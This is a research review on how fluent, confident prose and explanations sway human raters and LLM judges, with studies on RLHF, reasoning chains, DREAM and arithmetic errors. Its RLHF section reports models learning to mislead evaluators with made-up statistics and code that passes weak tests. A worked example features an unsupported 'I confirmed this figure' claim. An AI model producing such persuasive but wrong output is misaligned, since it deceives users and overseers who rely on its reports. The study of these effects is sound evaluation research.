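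The guarantee is still useful, but the objection limits what it means. A figure of 90% reflects the standard of the people who labelled the calibration answers, and a stricter reader would find more gaps. Evaluators can address much of this problem by stating who the reader is and what that reader may assume.

Results from *ReportLogic* suggest that explicit criteria reduce disagreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.37 without criteria, 0.67 with general ones and 0.71 with questions written for each pair. Some of the gain from 0.67 to 0.71 may come from annotators following the same hints. Agreement was lowest, at 0.42, on whether a report contradicts itself. That judgment should depend least on the reader, but contradictions may be hard to find in a long report.

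A more serious problem is that readers infer things that a text doesn't logically imply. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that validly derived conclusions can still mislead for this reason. If all the tanks in a building passed a pressure test, it follows that some of them passed. But someone who reads "some of the tanks passed" will probably think that others failed. *SoK* treats this as a limit on logical checking, but a less important one for arithmetic claims, where there is less unstated meaning for readers to infer.

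Chan and colleagues suggest using language models, which draw human-like inferences, to look for misleading conclusions. For the tank answer, an evaluator could give a model the three sentences and ask what reduced the electricity use. If the model named the new element, the evaluator would have an explicit claim to check against the dates.

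## How much does confident, fluent writing raise people's ratings?

People judge a statement true slightly more often when it is easy to read or when they have seen it before. Confident wording and persuasive arguments seem to matter more, because they make readers less likely to notice errors. Few experiments vary only one of these features, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

### Ease of reading and repetition

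Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. It describes the reader's experience, whereas evaluators score the fluency of the text itself. The two are related because well-written sentences are usually easier to process.

*Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow on a white background. After one reading, people judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the harder-to-read yellow ones true at about the chance rate. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If truth ratings follow a normal distribution, the easier-to-read statement would get the higher rating in about 54% of pairs, compared with 50% if ease of reading made no difference. Later experiments that varied visual contrast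 had mixed results, as Schmidt and Heck (2026) note in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect on truth ratings is larger and better established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements got truth ratings 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones, which means a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one in about 60% of pairs. This figure is corrected for publication bias, and the correction is needed because 96% of the studies in an earlier review reported significant results. The effect was 0.41 for ordinary factual statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily.

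Repetition may make a long report's main conclusion seem truer, because the report can state it in the summary, the body and the closing section. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, paraphrased repetition raised perceived truth at least as much as exact repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, found that perceived truth kept rising as people saw trivia statements up to 27 times. But these experiments mostly used short, separate statements, and readers may respond differently to a connected argument.

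### Confidence

In an early test in 2023, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and a separate group give the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

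The calculation includes only the errors that crowdworkers reported, so it doesn't prove that people care little about accuracy. A second experiment suggests that the crowdworkers missed most of the errors. In that experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They told the crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, then checked a sample of the texts themselves.

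| Style | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts, about a fifth for default ones and less than a tenth for assertive ones. The exact ratios are unreliable because the researchers checked only 300 texts, or about 60 per style. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and to contain fewer facts that could be wrong, so the styles differed in more than tone.

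Across texts, ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Hosking and colleagues warn that the causal direction is unclear, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. The hidden instructions provide better evidence of cause. Asking for an assertive style raised quality ratings only slightly, while the cautious style got the lowest ratings of all. Caution therefore seems to lower ratings more than assertiveness raises them, but the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which makes the effect of tone hard to isolate.

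Difficult vocabulary had less effect on error detection. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of texts in simple language and 4.4% of texts in complex language. The researchers found them in 25.0% of the simple texts and 18.6% of the complex ones.

The sentence "I confirmed this figure with a short script" makes the heater answer sound very confident. It gives the reader no new evidence about the figure, but it could easily discourage someone from repeating the calculation.

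### Training on human approval

If people miss errors in confident answers, training a model on their ratings could make its errors harder to spot. This is a risk of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People usually can't rate every answer during training, so a second model predicts their ratings, and those predictions serve as the reward.

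Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators judged each model's output from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program.

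| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

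In the reading task, better writing probably explains part of the change. Before RLHF, a model might begin by defending answer A and end up defending answer B, which made the error easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics.

The programs became harder to read, with a more complicated structure and fewer helper functions. Evaluators struggled to follow the code and relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The programming result is therefore evidence that training can produce wrong programs that pass quick checks, not that fluency is persuasive.

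When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not further training in general. However, the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward came from automatic tests standing in for human ratings. The effect could be much larger or smaller in the leading models of 2026.

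### Explanations and false trust

Chatbots often give reasons for their answers, and a reader who can't check the answer may rely on those reasons. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

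Each of five groups had 25 people. Everyone judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

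| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, which contradicts their claim that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it. A one-sided argument did raise acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14. Full reasoning barely changed acceptance of wrong answers. Explanations therefore seem to have helped people overall, though not much, since even the best groups judged only about 60% of answers correctly.

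Showing both sides gave the lowest false trust and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The idea is promising because an argument against an answer can include a specific check, such as recalculating the energy in the heater answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

People were also poor at telling which explanations had helped them. When they rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some of this gap could be because the two sets of ratings covered different problems.

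### Length and references

Length and references can make an answer look thorough even when the extra material is irrelevant. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, people preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations increased people's trust even when they were less accurate. Expressions of certainty such as "I am sure" also increased trust.

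In a December 2025 study by Oliveira and colleagues, three evaluators scored the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat gave to 23 questions. Two analysts assessed the same answers and then looked for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments. The evaluators tended to reward long, dense answers and many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. One evaluator criticised an answer as too brief although the analysts considered it complete.

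Asked about refunds on delayed buses, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386. The analysts found that the quality of Gemini's information did not match its length, but the evaluators did not always criticise the answer. In another test, the researchers asked about a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini said so, but then gave a speculative list of changes that UNESCO had made in the field, which none of the evaluators reported as a problem.

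These examples show how such mistakes happen, but not how many points an extra page or reference adds. The longer answers often had more references too, so measuring each effect would require versions of the same answer that differ only in length or only in references. The study also had only three evaluators, all researchers on the team.

Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Readers can check sources, but the number of sources is a poor guide to whether they support the answer. For example, Gemini generated a description of a summit in Brussels that never took place, with citations to credible pages on topics such a summit might have covered.

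### Knowledge, pay and time

Knowledge helps, but people don't always use it. Schmidt and Heck compare two models of how people judge repeated statements. In both, K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that repetition makes the person answer "true", and G is the chance of guessing "true" when neither happens. The models differ in which comes first:

- If knowledge comes first, the chance of accepting a false statement is (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G.
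- If repetition comes first, it is F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

Suppose K is 0.6, G is 0.5, and F is 0 for a new statement and 0.2 for a repeated one. People then accept 20% of new false statements. They accept 24% of repeated false statements if they consult their knowledge first and 36% if they don't. In both models, they accept 80% of new true statements and 84% of repeated ones. In the second model, therefore, repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, even on subjects they know.

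Schmidt and Heck's three experiments favour the second model, but they could not rule out the first if people know different amounts about true and false statements.

Palod and colleagues found a clearer benefit from knowledge. Among people who saw only the answers, accuracy was 80% on problems they said they could solve immediately and 47% on problems they said they couldn't solve. The 80% figure comes from a small number of judgments, but someone who can work out the answer plausibly depends less on how the model presents it. Specialist knowledge protects raters less when they have to look things up to check a claim. In *DeepFact*, for example, experts labelled only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly.

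Paying people for accuracy hasn't removed these effects. Ye and colleagues note that the repetition effect persists when people have an incentive to be accurate. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result from Wen and colleagues either. They paid evaluators in the reading task $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and these evaluators used the full three minutes on the model's answers from both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly more time on the programs the model wrote after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

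With more than three minutes to read the passage, people in Wen and colleagues' reading task would probably have judged answers better and been less influenced by the model's argument, though the study did not test other time limits. The questions were answerable from the passage, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

When participants judged whether statements were true at first reading, repetition later raised their truth ratings by only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Cues that particular statements were false reversed the effect on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

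Evaluators can ask raters to check specific claims before giving an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked reported errors more closely when the raters had first looked for errors themselves. They also recommend using trained raters who have an incentive to be accurate. These steps won't help with errors that raters never find, so it would be better to give raters of technical answers a calculator, the sources and enough time to use them.

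### When good writing is a fair cue

Readers can often reasonably treat the ease of processing a statement as a sign that it is true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that this cue is reliable if most statements a person has encountered are true. Suppose there are 100 true and 100 false statements on a subject, and someone has read 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. A statement that feels familiar then has an 80% chance of being true (40 out of 50), while an unfamiliar one has a 40% chance (60 out of 150).

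Fluent writing is a weaker sign of correctness in text from language models than in text from people, because a model can write a false statement as smoothly as a true one. In the Colombian law test, readability had no clear relation to correctness across models. Poor writing can still be a useful warning. Before RLHF, contradictions in a model's argument helped Wen and colleagues' evaluators reject wrong answers. A contradiction in a technical answer means that at least one of its claims is false, but the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

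Length can also be a fair cue when a question needs a detailed answer. The longest answers in the Colombian test came from one of the more accurate models. A rater who prefers long answers isn't necessarily making a mistake, so evaluators shouldn't simply subtract points for length. The same difficulty arises with LLM judges, which can also favour long or confident answers.

A clear explanation can also help people predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a model's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Participants predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation. Predicting a model's answer is different from judging whether it is right. Someone who reads the heater answer could correctly predict that the model would give 5.2 hours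 for twice as much water, although the true figure is about 7.

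## Do language-model judges mistake good writing for accuracy?

Language-model judges mistake good writing for accuracy often enough to matter. A judge's assessment of one quality affects its scores for others, and weaker judges accept more wrong answers when the accompanying reasoning is fluent. Stronger judges catch more of these errors, but they also reject right answers when the reasoning is disjointed. A judge with no search tool can only compare claims with what it learned in training, so a well-written report can keep a high score after its facts have gone out of date.

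### How one score affects another

When an evaluator asks for several scores in one reply, the judge writes them one after another, and each score becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If a judge gives the heater answer 9 out of 10 for coherence before scoring factuality, the 9 makes a high factuality score more likely, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The judge might have given a lower factuality score if it had scored factuality first.

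Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score each of SummEval's news summaries for coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the article), fluency and relevance in a single reply. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts, so its consistency score gave almost no information beyond its coherence score.

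Accuracy fell less than one might expect from that figure. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' when it scored coherence first in its reply, and 0.368 when it scored coherence last.

Criteria also affect each other when the judge scores them separately, so anchoring isn't the whole explanation. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, damaged 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, each of which should lower some scores without changing the others. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell for three kinds of damage.

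| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | Freedom from contradiction with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |

Spelling mistakes don't change any facts, yet they lowered the contradiction score a third as much as they lowered the grammar score. False facts affected the unrelated score even more, lowering the grammar score almost as much as the contradiction score. The judge could presumably detect the false facts because it had the source text. Without the source, it would still detect the spelling mistakes but might miss the false facts.

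GPT-4 responded better than GPT-3.5 to damage relevant to the criterion being scored, but was worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Hu and colleagues also told the judges to use only the given criterion, which brought slight and unstable improvements. The judges still reacted to grammar and contradictions when the prompt gave no criterion, so this behavior seems to be general rather than a result of misinterpreting the definitions.

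### A preference for predictable text

Stureborg and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4 prefers text that a language model finds easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to each word, or part of a word, given the text before it. A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between six equally likely words. The table gives the average perplexity of low-rated and high-rated summaries.

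| Quality | Rater | Summaries rated 2 | Summaries rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | GPT-4 | 8.15 | 5.34 |
| Coherence | Human experts | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | GPT-4 | 7.61 | 6.06 |
| Consistency | Human experts | 7.42 | 6.43 |

When scoring coherence, GPT-4 preferred predictable summaries far more strongly than the experts did. When scoring consistency, which measures faithfulness, the gap was 1.6 for GPT-4 and 1.0 for the experts, so the experts' scores showed much of the same pattern. The preference therefore distorted GPT-4's judgments of writing more than its judgments of accuracy. These results are only associations. Rewriting the same summary in more and less predictable words would test cause better, but Stureborg and colleagues didn't do this.

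### Tests of newer judges

Both of those studies used judges from 2023. In newer judges, an overall impression still affects separate scores, but perhaps no more than it does in people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Qwen, score 700 English student essays on several traits. Sunkavalli measured halo, the correlation that remains between a judge's trait scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the judge's severity.

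The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two trained human raters had halos of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, and no judge had a larger halo than the more affected rater on either set. An earlier comparison suggested that the judges were more affected than people, but the two groups had scored different essays, so Sunkavalli treats the question as open. The traits are aspects of essay writing, so the result doesn't show how much good prose raises a factuality score.

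Newer judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three low-cost LLM judges from 2026 and two classifiers that output probabilities instead of text. On criteria with ordered levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For chatbot replies, average agreement was 0.66 among the three LLM judges and one classifier, Jev, but 0.31 between those four judges and the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

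A second judge's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first was right. However, the experiment doesn't show that good writing caused the shared errors. Some of those errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric left out.

### Reasoning that persuades the judge

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator can show that reasoning to the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether this helps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2% right. Ten judges then accepted or rejected each answer, with and without the reasoning. These are the results for four of them:

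| Judge | Answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct verdicts, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 54.0% → 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

The reasoning misled the weaker judges. In one case it placed a Green Day song on the wrong album, and the rest of the explanation was consistent with that mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find errors, but it also rejected 44% of the right answers with the reasoning, up from about 9% without it.

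Even the strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model. Tu and colleagues think its reasoning looks convincing even when the answer is wrong. Some of the extra acceptances may have been correct, so a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that the judges got worse.

A second experiment tested what the judges were responding to. The researchers left Qwen3-8B's answers unchanged but added four true, irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as one about the Earth orbiting the Sun every 365 days. In another version, all four were false (100 days instead of 365). The added sentences make the whole less coherent, though each is fluent and Tu and colleagues describe the change as disrupting fluency. Of the answers, 44.8% were right. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted when the extra sentences came at the start.

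| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true sentences added | Four false sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Adding irrelevant sentences made every judge in the table reject more answers, though Llama 3 8B hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers, so it must have rejected nearly all the correct ones. The interruption seems to have mattered more than whether the added sentences were true. Qwen3-8B accepted fewer answers when the sentences were false than when they were true, but GPT-4o accepted slightly more.

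The same sentences usually had a smaller effect at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of the answers. A sudden remark about the Earth's orbit is also much stranger than ordinary clumsy writing, and a judge might reasonably treat it as a sign that the model had malfunctioned. The judges had to give their verdicts immediately, and might do better if they could reason about the answer first.

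### A judge with the writer's tools

Deep research reports are harder to judge because the writer has searched the web and the judge often can't. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the judge should have abilities similar to the writer's, which they call capability parity. Their judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, can search the web and look up papers and code. They compared it with two scores from DeepResearch Bench, a widely used benchmark. For the RACE score, an LLM judge compares a report with a reference report using a rubric for the question. The FACT score measures whether cited pages support the claims that cite them.

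To score reasoning, an agent (a model that can use tools) first researches the question. It then writes probing questions about the report, each with a plan for what to extract, what to look up and how to compare the two. A second agent carries out the plans. It starts the score at 10 and deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counterevidence.

The researchers tested this on ten questions, such as how a heatwave would affect demand for ice cream. For each question, they generated a sound report and a flawed one from the same sources. The flawed reports were equally fluent but contained circular arguments, unsupported causes, false equivalences or selective evidence. RACE scores were about 9% lower on average for the flawed reports, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones. The tool-using judge's reasoning scores were about 40% lower for the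 flawed reports.

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because RACE also covers qualities the flaws didn't affect, such as presentation. The more worrying result is that RACE sometimes scored the flawed report higher.

**Factuality.** The judge extracts the 30 most important claims and writes neutral search queries for each. For a claim that inflation fell to 2%, it would search for the current inflation rate, so as not to favour pages that repeat the claim. It collects passages for and against, labels the claim and calculates:

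factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

For the test, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a false one, both with citations that supported them. One false claim was that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles. They then replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones. FACT stayed at about 100%, while the search-based score fell by almost as much as the share of false claims rose.

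FACT's result was inevitable, since it measures faithfulness to the cited sources and every citation matched. Many of the false claims were easy to detect by search because they were well-known myths, such as a flat Earth and the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Many web pages refute these myths, but few refute an obscure technical error. The test also used separate claims, so it shows the limits of citation checking but doesn't measure the influence of good prose.

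**Outdated information.** An agent searches for current facts and turns them into yes/no questions. On the legal status of TikTok in the United States, one question was whether the report gave the divestiture deadline as 23 January 2026. RACE's rubric asked more generally whether the report gave the deadline and explained possible extensions, which an outdated report could also do. The researchers generated three versions of reports on 20 fast-changing topics and averaged the scores:

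| Score | Current to December 2025 | Nothing after January 2025 | Nothing after January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| RACE, insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Search-based coverage | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |

The RACE scores barely changed for reports that were about a year out of date. They fell for the oldest reports, but almost half of the drop in comprehensiveness came from one report on Sudan's civil war that scored zero. On the current pope, the comprehensiveness score rose from 48.3 to 55.8 as the information got older, while the coverage score fell from 64 to 0. The coverage score wasn't perfect either, since it rose for two topics when the information was a year old.

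### How much the DREAM results prove

These experiments show that a judge without tools can miss serious faults in a fluent report. They give only a rough idea of how often this happens, because they used 10, 15 and 20 items and the researchers tested their own method on faults it was designed to find. People rated the judge's questions highly for relevance and clarity, but that doesn't show whether its final scores are right.

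Good writing and accuracy can also go together. Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source research systems, and the one built with Smolagents ranked first on both writing and factuality. Citation scores matched factuality less well than writing scores did. LangChain's system had the highest citation score (15.9 out of 100) but the lowest factuality score (44.6), while the Smolagents system scored 4.8 on citations and 58.2 on factuality.

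*CompareDR* gives more reason to be cautious about the benefits of search. Its judge can look up important claims before it compares two reports. The judge agreed with people on 69 of 80 pairs, both with and without the results of those checks in its scoring. Agreement was lowest on the quality of evidence, at 58.75%. People may not have noticed the errors that the checks found, so agreement with their preferences is a weak test of accuracy.

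In the same benchmark's test with deliberately worsened reports, RACE identified 20 of 40 as worse, and the judge that could look up claims identified 19. RACE identified only 12 of 40 improvements, while the other judge identified 32. RACE is therefore a weak judge of evidence, but it does detect some losses of quality. Results would probably be lower on new reports, because the evaluators tuned each method's threshold for a tie on these same reports.

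Ben Avraham and colleagues list the added delay and cost of search as limitations of their method. They give no price, but the document-reading checker in *DeepFact* cost about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. The evaluation in *CompareDR* used 688 million tokens, only 108 million of them for verification, so reading and comparing long reports can use more tokens than checking claims.

The scores also depend on the search results. If the writer and the judge use the same search engine, one misleading page can lead both to the same error. The factuality formula excludes claims without enough evidence, so the heater answer could again get a perfect score because its false claims weren't counted. By the principle of capability parity, the judge of that answer would need a calculator as well as a search engine.

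### Simpler remedies

An evaluator can prevent anchoring on earlier scores by requesting each score separately. Stureborg and colleagues recommend this, and Sunkavalli found that it cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. Halo fell for five of the six. The cost rises by much less than the number of requests. But separate calls don't give the judge any new evidence, and Rao and Callison-Burch found the same shared errors whether their judges scored one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once.

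**Reference answers.** A reference gives the judge that evidence. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of using one: breaking the answer into claims, breaking the reference into claims, doing both, or doing neither. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on two sets of 400 answers. In the first set, half the answers were wrong, usually repeating a common misconception. In the second, half gave only part of the reference.

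| What the judge breaks into claims | Right or wrong answers | Complete or partial answers | Tokens per answer, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 475 |
| Neither | 96.8% | 72.0% | 410 |
| The reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 526 |
| Both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 701 |

With a reference, the judge detected nearly all the misconceptions whichever method it used. Omissions were harder to detect. The judge marked only 16% of the partial answers as incomplete when it checked just the claims in the answer, compared with 87% when it went through the claims in the reference.

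Real answers would be harder to judge than the complete answers here, which were exact copies of the reference. Strictness can also be a drawback. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by a looser standard, checking each answer's own claims did slightly better than judging each answer as a whole.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores also shift with the score attached to a reference answer and with the order of the rubric. Someone who knows the answer has to write the reference, and references go out of date. They work better for a question with one correct answer, like the one about the heater, than for an open research question.

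Hiding the prose from a judge prevents it from rewarding good style. DREAM's factuality score partly does this, because it is based on claims extracted from the report and judged separately, as in FActScore and its successors. But no one has compared DREAM's verdicts on the same claims with and without the surrounding prose, so we don't know how much hiding the style helps.

The reasoning experiment comes closest to such a test, and it suggests that the best choice depends on the judge. Hiding the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share of correct verdicts from 33.2% to 58.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84.0% to 75.8%. Hiding the prose also hides errors in how claims connect, such as a false "because" or events in the wrong order, so an evaluator who hides it needs to check those connections separately.

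## Why do models get numbers wrong?

A model can recall a figure wrongly, copy it wrongly, make an arithmetic mistake, mix up units, or write a figure that has no basis. Running code prevents most arithmetic mistakes but does little about the other four errors.

### Where a wrong number comes from

The table gives an example of each kind for the water-heater question, with a check that would catch it.

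| Origin | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misremembered | Water needs 4.91 kJ per kg per degree (correct: 4.19) | Look up the constant |
| Miscopied | The tank loses 4.1 kWh a day (the leaflet says 1.4) | Compare with the source |
| Miscalculated | 200 × 4.19 × 45 kJ comes to 7.8 kWh (correct: 10.5) | Redo the calculation |
| Wrong unit | The job takes 37,710 kWh (correct: 37,710 kJ) | Carry the units through each step |
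| Invented | The tank loses 1.6 kWh a day (nobody has measured it) | Ask where the figure comes from |

A reader can rarely tell from an answer where a number such as the 7.8 kWh came from, but can find the error by redoing the calculation, whatever caused it. An invented figure is harder to check because there may be no correct value to compare it with.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues sort errors in a similar way. Their schema for answers about scientific papers has 20 error patterns in seven categories, and it separates invented numbers from wrong details in a broadly correct answer. In one wrong detail, the model's answer gave the differences between methods as under 2% to 16%, but the range in the paper was 1–14%. Eight of the ten scientists pointed out wrong details (including wrong terms) when they read answers without a checklist. Only one mentioned invented numbers, and no others did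 when they used the checklist. Either such numbers were rare in these answers or the scientists missed them. The schema has no separate pattern for miscalculation or wrong units, probably because the system mostly reported the contents of papers and did few calculations.

### How models read and write digits

Language models process text as tokens, and the boundaries between tokens don't follow place value. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token "123" stands for 1,230,000 in that number but for 123,000 in 123456.

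Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave models 10,000 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

- In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a shift of one place gives 5,679,006.
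- In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. An example is 11 + 19 = 20.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. This suggests that token boundaries contribute to misalignment, but they can't be the whole cause, because models that read each digit separately tended to make more misalignment errors.

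Some arithmetic errors are too small to notice. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader checking whether the results were about the right size would have missed most of the errors.

Models also favour small digits. Under Benford's law, which holds for many real-world collections of numbers, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They then wrote arithmetic questions whose correct answers use all ten digits equally often, and six open models still produced too many small digits. When Mistral-7B got an answer wrong, its first wrong digit was even more likely to be a small one.

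Shao and colleagues traced the preference to the last layers of the models, and mainly to a small set of neurons there. To test whether those neurons cause errors, they switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1. In one case, a model had worked out −5,240 but wrote −5,241 in its next line. With the neurons off, it copied the number correctly.

Across four models and four tasks, this corrected between 0.2% and 5% of answers, but accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 percentage points and sometimes fell. On simple equations, for example, it corrected 5.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, so it must also have made more than 4% of the answers wrong that had been right. Digit bias therefore seems to be a real but minor cause of errors, at least in these models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

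### Stating a procedure and carrying it out

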